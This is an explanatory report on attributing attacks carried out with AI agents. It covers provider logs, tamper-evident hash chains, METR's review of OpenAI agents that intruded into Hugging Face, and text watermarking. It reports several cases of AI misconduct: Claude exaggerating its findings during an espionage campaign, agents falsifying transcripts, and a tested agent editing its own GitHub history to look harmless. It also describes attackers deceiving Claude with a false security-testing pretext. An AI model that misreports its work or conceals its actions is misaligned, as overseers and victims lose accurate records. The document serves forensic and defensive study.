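Confidence is separate from probability and describes the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analysts' understanding of the subject. Suppose two investigators both think there is an 85% chance that a particular gang carried out an attack. The first has payment records, server logs and matching reports from two victims, while the second has a tip from one informant. The second should have much lower confidence, because one new fact about the informant could change the estimate a lot.

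The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, reports that sentences containing both had confused senior readers. A judgement on the Matplotlib incident might read: "The agent probably wrote the attack without direction. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on an anonymous operator's account." Shambaugh's 75% gives a likelihood but no confidence level.

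Directive 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University found that agencies all put the main emphasis on the quality of sources, while only some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. ODNI's 2018 guide does provide definitions for cyber attribution:

- High confidence means that the evidence and context, taken together, are beyond a reasonable doubt and there is no reasonable alternative.
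- Moderate confidence means that they are clear and convincing, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives.
- Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps in the information.

These definitions don't fit the directive well, because "no reasonable alternative" and "more than half" mostly describe how likely the named attacker is to be guilty, which the directive tells analysts to express separately from confidence. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, a security company's adaptation of another ODNI scale, high confidence generally indicates sound argument, consistent high-quality reporting from multiple sources, and few gaps or assumptions. "High confidence" can mean different things in two reports, so readers need to know which definition the writer used.

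A high-confidence attribution may not secure a conviction, even though its wording resembles the standards that courts use. Garzoni (2024), who formerly worked in the FBI's cyber division, points out in *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* that intelligence assessments do not follow the rules of evidence, and that prosecutors have to convert them into something a court can use, which is hard. He also notes a debate over whether likelihood terms suit attribution, since the event has already happened. This objection seems weaker, because investigators can still be unsure what happened, and a probability is a reasonable way to express that.

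### Deciding what to publish

Garzoni distinguishes attribution from its public disclosure, since a government can know who attacked it and choose to keep quiet. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that governments use different channels to attribute attacks publicly, including political statements, technical reports, criminal cases and sanctions.

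Public attributions also vary in how much evidence they give. On 7 October 2016, ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security announced that the intelligence agencies were confident that Russia was behind the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that the statement offered no evidence. Rob Joyce, then the National Security Agency's cybersecurity director, said at an event covered by SC Media that a White House statement such as the one on the NotPetya attack reflects "100 percent" confidence, which is above the top of the directive's scale. *Who Did It?*, an article on standards of proof, observes that states have avoided specifying how much evidence an attribution needs, a gap that also matters for state responsibility under international law.

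Investigators have good reasons to withhold evidence. Publishing it can expose an informant or a surveillance method, and attackers learn from it. Kaspersky told Rid and Buchanan that the operators of Careto dismantled the operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report. Naming the wrong attacker also does damage. Unit 42 warns that defenders who trust a wrong attribution may prepare for the wrong threat.

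Rid and Buchanan nevertheless argue for more openness than agencies are used to, because publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets other people find errors and add evidence, and helps potential victims defend themselves. Their best example of others adding evidence is Stuxnet, where several companies and research institutes each analysed different parts of the code. They also observe that the most detailed public attributions come from companies. But companies have their own reasons to publish. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on how the industry describes attackers, notes that these descriptions vary with a research team's visibility, position and incentives, and that subscriptions to the reports may cost customers six figures.

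### Anthropic's attribution of an espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published an account of a spying campaign it had detected in September. It reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations around the world and had succeeded in a few cases. They had persuaded Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It assessed with high confidence that the operator was a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

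This case involves at least two attributions, and the evidence for them is very different. Anthropic ran the model on its own service, so it had records of the attackers' requests, Claude's replies, the commands Claude issued through its tools, and the times and accounts involved. It could know the model was Claude without comparing styles, much as a phone company knows a call went through its network. Nobody could have faked a resemblance to Claude in those records without using Claude.

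The records are less complete for the rest of the campaign. Anthropic could not see work that the attackers did by hand or with another company's model, so its 80 to 90% figure is best read as an estimate made without seeing all the work. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. A transcript in which Claude announces a successful break-in is therefore better evidence of what Claude wrote than of what happened to the victim.

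Anthropic inferred that the Chinese state sponsored the people using the accounts. An account on Anthropic's service does not reliably show who its user works for, and a state-backed group would presumably disguise its name, payment and location. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, Anthropic had exceptionally good tactical evidence and had to draw a strategic conclusion from it.

Security researchers soon complained that little of the evidence for that conclusion was public. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report gave no indicators of compromise, which are the IP addresses, domains and file hashes that such reports normally include so that others can search their own systems. Outsiders therefore could not confirm or refute the attribution, for example by checking whether earlier Chinese campaigns had used the same servers.

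Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave the news site CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution. He cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours and paused for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company may have seen more of the evidence than the public did.

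This reply makes the attribution more plausible, but readers still can't check it. The infrastructure overlap could be strong evidence, depending on which servers matched and who else could have used them. Rid and Buchanan list working hours among the things that are easy to fake. Anthropic's report said the attackers relied mainly on common open-source tools, so hashes of those tools would not have identified anyone, but that doesn't explain why the report left out the servers. Readers have good reason to accept that the model was Claude, but Anthropic is asking them to trust its judgement that the Chinese state was involved, much as ODNI asked readers to trust its judgement in October 2016.

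### What carries over to models

Evidence from infrastructure works much as it did before. An agent still needs servers, accounts, credentials and file storage, and someone has to pay for the computing. If investigators seize a machine that was running a harness, its network logs may show requests to a particular developer's service. That would be stronger evidence of which model was used than the harness's name, although the requests might go through a reseller, and an open-weight model on the same machine would produce no such traffic. Records held separately by a victim and a developer also remain useful, as the matches between Hugging Face's files and OpenAI's showed.

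Motive helps much less in identifying an AI model. A traditional hacking group tends to serve one sponsor or one business, so its choice of victims helps identify it, whereas millions of unrelated people use Claude or GPT for different purposes. Stolen defence documents may suggest that the operator was a government, but that government could have used any capable model. Motive can identify a developer when the developer is also the operator, as with the agents that searched Hugging Face's systems for a benchmark's name, but this is unusual.

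Tradecraft becomes a more ambiguous indicator when an AI agent carries out the attack. ODNI's guide ranks it highest because people's habits are hard to change, but an agent's habits come partly from its model's training and partly from its harness and its operator's instructions. Two unconnected criminals may therefore attack in similar ways because they use the same model, and an analyst applying Unit 42's criteria for a cluster, such as similar techniques within a short period, could easily merge them into one group. An analyst could also mistake one operator for two. Unit 42 treats a sudden change of technique as a possible sign of a different actor, but an operator can cause such a change just by switching models, which MJ Rathbun's operator said they did routinely.

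Language, working hours and skill also reveal less about an operator who uses an AI agent. The agent can write fluent Spanish for someone who speaks none, and it can work through the night while the operator sleeps. The times of the operator's instructions may still show when they work, but usually the developer has those records and the victim does not. Stuxnet's sophistication narrowed the suspects to a few governments, but an operator with little skill can now rely on the skill of a model.

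Unit 42's six-month observation period would be hard to apply to a model. A developer may replace a model or shut it down within that time, as OpenAI did with its prototype after the Hugging Face intrusion. Analysts could also compile a long, consistent record of one operator using several models, or of hundreds of operators using one model.

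## Records kept by developers and deployers

An agent's requests to a hosted model all pass through servers, and whoever runs those servers can record them. A good record directly identifies the model and the account, whereas the agent's language and working hours may reveal little about its operator. But records can be missing, incomplete or false, and the company that holds them may have reasons not to want anyone to read them.

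### What a useful record holds

Each time a harness needs a model's next step, it sends text to the provider (the company whose servers run the model, usually its developer) and gets text back. The provider can store both. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early case for keeping such activity logs, argues that they let investigators tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. A log that could do this would hold most of the following:

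| Item | What it records | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Login, access key and payment details | Who was the deployer or operator? |
| Model version | The exact weights that produced the reply | Which model was it, and who trained it? |
| System prompt | Standing instructions sent with each request | What had the deployer told the agent to do? |
| Inputs | User messages, documents, results from tools | Did the operator order the act, or did something the agent read set it off? |
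| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed | Can an investigator reproduce the output? |
| Outputs | Replies and written reasoning | Did this model write the text or code in question? |
| Tool calls | Commands the model asked the harness to run | Did the model's conduct cause the harm? |
| Network traffic | Connections made by the harness's machine | Did the command actually reach the victim? |
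| Timestamps | When each event happened | Do these events line up with the victim's log? |

A model usually chooses each next word partly at random. Its sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is, and the seed, which fixes the random choices. If an investigator reruns the logged input on the logged model version with the same settings, the result should match the logged output or come close to it. A very different result is a reason to doubt the log but does not prove it false, because hardware differences can also change the output.

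One company rarely holds every item in the table. The harness usually runs on a machine that the deployer or operator controls, so they have the network traffic and the provider doesn't. If the deployer bought access through a reseller, the provider's account record may identify only the reseller.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what companies should put in an incident report and what they should keep in case investigators ask for it. The lists are meant to help find out why an agent failed, but most of the information also helps to establish which agent it was. Reports would give the exact model and system version, any settings that aren't sensitive, a basic description of the agent's tools, and a redacted log. Companies would keep the complete inputs and outputs for the model and for each part of the harness, along with timestamps, location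 data, and anonymised user and session identifiers. They would also keep a history of changes to each model version and a record of whether the agent got access to each tool with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or through an account it created for itself.

Anonymised identifiers protect customers if a log leaks, but someone has to keep the key that links the identifiers to real accounts. Without it, investigators can't use the log to identify an operator.

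*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain. The reports should include everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, and the identity it used for each tool call. The identity matters because agents delegate. If a user's assistant passes a job to a second agent, which uses a company-wide login to delete some files, the deletion appears under the company's login and can be traced to the user only through a record of the delegation. The paper also distinguishes the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. For MJ Rathbun, the relevant record would be the operator's messages and approvals over those 59 hours, but Shambaugh never had them.

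Attribution is also harder when an agent changes models. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that investigators may need to combine the logs of different agents when one is in effect a continuation of another. This would have applied to the agent MJ Rathbun, whose operator said they switched between providers.

### Joining a provider's record to a victim's trace

Because a provider doesn't see the attack arrive and the victim doesn't see the model, investigators connect their records by looking for values that appear in both.

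Suppose a hospital's server log shows that at 02:14:11 someone used a stolen staff password to upload a file called inv_7Qk2.zip. The hospital gives the file name and time to a provider, which searches its stored tool calls. It finds a session in which the model sent its harness a call to upload a file with that name at 02:14:09. The next input in the session is the harness's message that the upload succeeded. The provider can then look up the session's model version, system prompt and account.

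The internet address in the hospital's log may not be enough to link the incident to the provider's records. The provider only sends text to the harness, which runs the command from its own machine or a rented one. The hospital sees that machine's address, while the provider may see a different one, such as a proxy's. The deployer's network records could link the two by showing that the harness received the command and opened a connection to the hospital two seconds later.

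A match is stronger when fewer unrelated sessions would also match. A random file name is close to unique, but a standard scanning command could appear in thousands of sessions, and on a busy service some of them would probably fall within a few seconds of the right time. Clocks also disagree, which Pustozerova and colleagues list among the technical obstacles to reporting. The match is still good if the provider's clock runs 40 seconds behind the hospital's for all twenty matched events. But if the gap varies between five seconds and ten minutes, the two logs may have recorded different events.

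Events that don't match the provider's records may have another source. If the hospital counts 300 hostile actions and the provider's sessions account for only 120, the other 180 may have come from a different model, a different account or a person typing commands.

### Records an attacker left exposed

Investigators sometimes obtain the operator's own records. In July 2026, Unit 42 reported on a hacker, known as knaithe and KnYuan, who instructed an AI agent over Telegram. In response to one instruction, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory instead of a separate folder, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. The workspace contained configuration files, access keys for AI services, attack scripts, target lists, command history and the agent's session logs.

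The configuration files showed that the harness was Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, and that it connected directly to the service run by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. But configuration files show only what an operator set up, and this operator had also set up Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and a tool called Qwen Code with four Chinese models available. With the configuration files alone, an investigator would have had seven candidate models.

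The session logs showed that DeepSeek's model ran the autonomous attacks. In a session from 7 May 2026, it chose a flaw in the program Langflow, found 84 installations, failed to break in and concluded that Langflow wasn't worth more effort. It then compared ten families of products and moved on to n8n, a workflow tool, where it also failed. Claude Code's history had only ten entries over three sessions, all model checks, connection tests or a request to install a package. Qwen Code had two sessions.

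Unit 42 could not verify that the hacker had used Codex, because the hacker had switched off local storage of its responses and Unit 42 found no chat logs. The hacker had, however, given Codex full access to the directories where they developed attacks. The storage setting did not affect the records OpenAI kept for its own safety systems. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused requests and had already disabled an account that it believed was linked to the campaign. The hacker reached Codex through a proxy service, which may be why OpenAI said only that it believed the account was linked.

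The logs also limit how much harm can be attributed to DeepSeek's model. None of the autonomous attacks that Unit 42 reconstructed succeeded. The confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, came from operations the hacker carried out by hand. If one of those organisations had learned that its intruder ran a DeepSeek agent, it could easily have blamed the model for the theft. The evidence that the agent acted independently is also slightly weaker than it looks. Unit 42 recovered no operator input after the initial task in the May session, but the operator may have given further instructions that were not recovered.

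All these files came from a machine that the hacker controlled, and the hacker had deleted at least one target list, so they could have edited the logs as well. That seems unlikely, because they also published their own access keys. DeepSeek could check the logs by looking up those keys in its own records, which should also show the exact model version. Unit 42 identifies the model only as DeepSeek.

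### Making changes to a log detectable

Investigators would have less reason to worry about edited logs if an edit always left a trace. One way to achieve this is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that changing one character gives a completely different string and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. The log stores a hash with every entry, computed from the entry itself and the previous hash:

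$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $h_i$ is its hash and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. A log with three entries might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 02:14:05, account A opens a session with model version M | $h_1 = H(h_0, e_1)$ |
| $e_2$ | 02:14:09, model calls tool: upload inv_7Qk2.zip | $h_2 = H(h_1, e_2)$ |
| $e_3$ | 02:14:12, tool returns: upload complete | $h_3 = H(h_2, e_3)$ |

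Suppose someone at the provider later changes $e_2$ to "list files". Anyone who recomputes $H(h_1, e_2)$ now gets a value that differs from the stored $h_2$, which reveals the edit. The forger can replace $h_2$ to match, but $h_3$ was computed from the old $h_2$, so the forger must also recompute $h_3$ and, in a longer log, every later hash.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute the hashes in a fraction of a second, leaving a consistent chain with a false entry in it. A hash chain therefore does not protect against tampering by its keeper until someone else has a copy of a hash. If the provider gave the original third hash, $h_3$, to an outsider at 02:15, the recomputed $h_3$ will not match it. The same copy also reveals whether the end of the log has been deleted. The chain alone cannot show this, because the first two entries still form a valid log.

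The outsider can be a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time. The signature shows that the log existed in that form by then, but not when the events happened, because the provider could have written all three entries a minute before requesting the timestamp. A hash reveals practically nothing about a long log, so the provider can share the hash without disclosing customers' conversations.

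The more often the provider deposits a hash of its records, the less it can rewrite without detection. If it deposits one every midnight and learns at noon of an intrusion at 02:14, it could have edited the record undetected for the past ten hours and can still do so for another twelve. Daily deposits are enough when discovery takes more than a day. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until 13 July 2026 and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, so with daily deposits, anyone checking the hashes could have detected changes made to the relevant records after the alert.

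A provider could also keep two chains, one with the upload and one without it, and show each to a different audience. Both would pass every internal check. Using several witnesses guards against this, because they can compare the hashes they received and see whether the provider gave them different histories.

None of this can show that an entry was true when the provider wrote it. If the software records the wrong model version, the chain preserves that error. Agents can also introduce errors. METR found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and a hash chain over those transcripts would still have verified.

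A hash chain also cannot show that a log is complete, because an action that was never logged leaves no gap in the hashes. The only way to find such an action is to compare the log with a record from another source, such as the victim's server log or the deployer's network traffic.

A separate record is more useful as evidence if the agent can't write to it. In August 2026 the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reviewed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent under test edited its earlier public activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. The firm suggests asking whether agents need the ability to change systems that may later serve as evidence, and keeping a separate, unalterable log where they do. Pustozerova and colleagues also want the full text that a model was processing to be stored in tamper-proof form.

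### When the record keeper has something to lose

Even with a perfect log, the company that holds it decides where to search and, unless a court or regulator steps in, what to hand over. *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs wanted the data that the car had captured around the moment of impact, but Tesla said it could not find it. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. Tesla later found that copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of concealment, and Tesla denied hiding anything deliberately. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible for the crash, and its share of the damages came to about $243 million.

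The plaintiffs could get the data without proving bad faith because the car, which Tesla did not have, was a second source. A hosted model leaves no comparable physical evidence, so the provider may have the only copy of the records unless the deployer or operator kept session logs, as the hacker in Unit 42's case did. If the provider has the only copy and reports that a search found nothing, an outsider can't tell whether the search was careful or whether the report is true.

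Outside review is one answer. The most detailed example so far is METR's review of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

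OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window starting on 7 July, which is when nearly all the transcripts that METR reviewed begin. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, and whether they had tried to conceal it. These topics were out of scope:

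- earlier incidents during training, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes worked
- whether the claims in OpenAI's own report were correct

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets and cut some details about how the main model was trained. METR could state whether anything important was missing, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

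METR's most useful step for attribution was to test whether it had received all the relevant transcripts. It took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. By the second visit it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 15 sampled messages that concerned Hugging Face, METR could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. This time METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely agent, leaving one unexplained.

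Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone with the smaller set. But a reviewer who accepted it would have drawn conclusions about the whole attack from less than a third of the activity, and could not have seen the problem from the transcripts alone. Both records came from OpenAI, so the test would not have detected the gap if the company had removed the same agents from both.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them. In a check of 20 actions against exact times from OpenAI, the estimates were off by a few minutes at most. METR expects that some others are off by hours, which would make those actions hard to match to a victim's log. There was also so much text that METR had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but was not confident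 that it would have caught them. It also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its wish not to discourage future invitations influenced some of its drafting decisions.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers set up secure access programmes before any incident occurs. If an incident were serious enough, investigators could work on site or through a special connection, using the same model version and surrounding software as in the incident. OpenAI's shutdown of Internal Model 1 ruled this out in the Hugging Face case. The shutdown was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody outside the company could rerun a logged input to check whether the output matched.

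OpenAI could have declined any request METR made. The EU's AI Office has more power over the systems it supervises directly, which Pustozerova and colleagues describe as those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act allow the Office to inspect premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system or retain data, and appoint independent experts. The Office can impose fines for incorrect or misleading answers. But an order to retain data can't recover what has already been deleted. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a victim can't assume that the material will be available for a lawsuit.

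### How long the records last

Providers delete most customer records on a schedule to protect privacy and limit costs. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Retention terms differ between products and change over time, so an investigator needs the terms that applied on the day of the incident.

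A 30-day retention period is short compared with the delays in the cases so far. Swarm traces reported the agents' chains of links to Hugging Face on 21 September, ten weeks after the intrusion. If the attacker had been an ordinary customer on a 30-day schedule, the provider would have deleted the requests by mid-August unless it had already flagged them. The longer retention period for violations helps only if the provider noticed the misuse at the time, but investigators need the log most when the provider missed it. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies pick one important agent workflow and check what they could reconstruct from records alone, including which records would still exist after 90 days.

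Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins. The default would be longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or handle financial decisions. Companies would then hold more sensitive material for longer, which data-protection law discourages.

OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. Billing records may still show that an account was active at the time of an attack, but the provider can't search for a file name or a line of code it never stored. The customer's own logs then become the main record, even though the customer may be the suspect. Ezell and colleagues recommend strict eligibility rules for these contracts, partly to make misuse less likely.

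The EU AI Act will eventually set minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for listed uses such as recruitment or law enforcement and systems that serve as safety components of regulated products. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, requires otherwise. A provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, which may not be the company that trained the model. Deployers have the same six-month minimum, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

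None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's 2026 amendments moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

When the EU AI Act's logging rules do apply, they may not help much with attribution. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act prescribes no specific fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, and that the six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually. Article 12 lists the required log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and that list omits the model version. A general-purpose coding agent would not normally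 count as high-risk, so the rules would probably not have covered MJ Rathbun or the hacker in Unit 42's report.

They also require companies to keep only the logs under their control, which excludes logs from any copy of an open-weight model that somebody else runs. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. If the hacker in Unit 42's case had run one on a private server, the session logs on the hacker's machine would have been the only record of what the model did, and the hacker could have deleted them.

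## Watermarks and signed provenance records

A mark in a model's output travels with the text or image, unlike a log, which stays with whoever keeps it. A victim who has only a threatening email might therefore be able to find out which developer's model wrote it. A watermark is a statistical signal that the developer's software embeds in the output and that a detector can find with a key. A signed provenance record is a statement attached to a file or web request, with a digital signature that shows whose key made it. Both identify the developer much more reliably than the operator.

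### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a text watermark that is fairly easy to follow step by step. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. The watermark changes the draw:

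1. The software uses the previous token and a key to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for each green token, which makes green tokens more likely.
4. It draws the next token and starts again with a new green list.

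With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. This affects the output most when the model has several good options. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green, the software picks "overcast" about 88% of the time instead of 50%. But if a red token has a 99.9% probability without the watermark, the software still picks it more than 99% of the time, even if every alternative is green.

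The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, of which G are green, the score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that difference for text written without the key.

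Suppose T = 200, γ = 0.25 and G = 90. Chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. Under the normal approximation, text written without the key would score at least that high with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 30 billion. The approximation is rough this far from the average. The exact binomial calculation, which *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses for this watermark, gives about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, twenty times higher. Both probabilities are tiny, but an expert witness should probably give the exact one.

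Both figures hold only if each token's colour is independent of the others, and repeated text violates this condition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name will contain extra green tokens by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

The figures also assume one text and one key, chosen in advance. Suppose a developer gave each of 100 million accounts its own key, and an investigator tried them all on the same text. The probability that at least one innocent account's key would score 6.5 or more is roughly 100 million × 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or 0.3%, but about 6% with the exact binomial figure. False matches are much more likely with looser thresholds. If each of 20 developers' detectors has a 1% false positive rate, a human-written text has about an 18% chance of matching at least one. Anyone who reports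 a match should also report how many keys and passages they tried.

### The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

The green-list method slightly changes the model's probabilities, but SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, can leave them unchanged and control only the randomness used to sample from them. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes this as a tournament in which the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudo-random number for each candidate, called a g-value. In each round the candidate with the higher g-value advances, and the final winner becomes the next token. Over a long passage, the chosen tokens have higher g-values than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can recompute the values and average them.

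Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) confirms that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic and Google have different keys, so a test for Claude's watermark does not indicate whether Gemini wrote a passage. An investigator with an anonymous text would need to approach each developer separately.

OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it combines the randomness of green lists with an older method, proposed by Scott Aaronson, that keeps the model's probabilities unbiased. Limiting how much of the randomness the watermark may use helps reduce repetitive text but makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect.

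### How often detectors find the mark

Watermark detection depends heavily on text length. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on the open-weight models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's own results for textGrain in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

| Watermark | Text | Tokens | Detected | False positive rate aimed for | Source |
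|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | News-style prose | 200 | 98.4% | 0.003% | Kirchenbauer and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text | Prose answers | 200 | 39% | 1% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text | Prose answers | 400 | 56–59% | 1% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| textGrain | Psychology | 200 | about 80% | 1% | Rijo |
| textGrain | Psychology | 400 | about 95% | 1% | Rijo |

These rows don't show which method is best, because the models and texts differ. The green-list result came from OPT-1.3B, a small, old model. Its next word was probably less predictable than a current model's, which makes a watermark easier to embed. Dao and colleagues reported a 97.8% detection rate for SynthID-Text, using a different model and 1,000-token passages. But a short passage can easily escape detection, so failure to find a watermark is weak evidence that the model wasn't involved.

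Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, treats 200 tokens as the boundary for very short texts. That is about 150 words, which is longer than many phishing emails. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers.

Code is harder to watermark than prose because often only one token will work. After `for (i=0; i<n;` a programmer or a model will almost certainly write `i++`. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, Nemecek and colleagues' detector scored 0.78 and 0.82 on prose from the two models but only 0.55 and 0.57 on code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with the watermark on and off.

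Shell commands, the short instructions an agent types to run programs, should be even harder to watermark. A command to list a folder contains only a few tokens and almost no free choices. The longer scripts an agent leaves behind may contain comments, where Anthropic says its watermark can still work. An intruder's ransom note is therefore likely to carry a stronger watermark than the commands used in the attack.

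### When a 1% false positive rate is higher

A watermark detector with an advertised false positive rate of 1% may wrongly flag human writing much more often with the key that the developer uses. Many watermarks guarantee the rate only as an average over all possible keys. In an example from Dao and colleagues, the false positive rate is zero for 90% of keys and 10% for the rest, which averages to 1%. A developer that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of human writing until it changed keys.

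Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys per watermark on collections of unmarked text. OpenAI's detector isn't public, so they rebuilt its textGrain watermark from the technical report. On the worst collection for each method, 14.7% of green-list keys and 4.5% of textGrain keys had false positive rates above 1.5%. Some textGrain keys had more than double the advertised rate. These high rates occur because human texts share common phrases, and a key may by chance favour many of them.

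SynthID-Text has a trained detector with no formula for its false positive rate, so users have to set its threshold by running it on unmarked text. Dao and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on ordinary web pages, and the detector worked well on similar pages. At that threshold, however, it flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code on average. They suspect, but cannot confirm, that the deployed systems use this kind of detector. A company could avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold for code, but a positive result on an attacker's script deserves very little weight until the company shows that it has done so.

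One remedy is a much stricter threshold. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, Dao and colleagues propose running the detector at 0.0025%, which is 0.5% × 0.5%. If the average rate over all keys is at most 0.0025%, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since those keys alone would otherwise push the average over the limit. The chance of drawing one of those keys and the chance of a false alarm with any other key are then each at most 0.5%, which adds up to at most 1%. On 1,000-token texts, the stricter threshold barely reduced detection for textGrain and lowered it from 97.8% to 93.4% for a simpler SynthID detector. The loss is larger on short passages. The remedy requires a formula that holds for any text, so it does not work for the trained detector.

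### Marks that encode an account or a version

A positive result for Claude's watermark means a Claude model was probably involved. It doesn't identify the operator, and it may not identify the version, since Anthropic has not disclosed how many keys it uses or how it assigns them.

A watermark could also carry a short message, such as a model version or an account number. In this kind of multi-bit watermark, the message selects which key or which split of the vocabulary the software uses, and the detector recovers the message by checking which one fits the text. Alternatively, a developer could give each customer a separate key and check which one matches.

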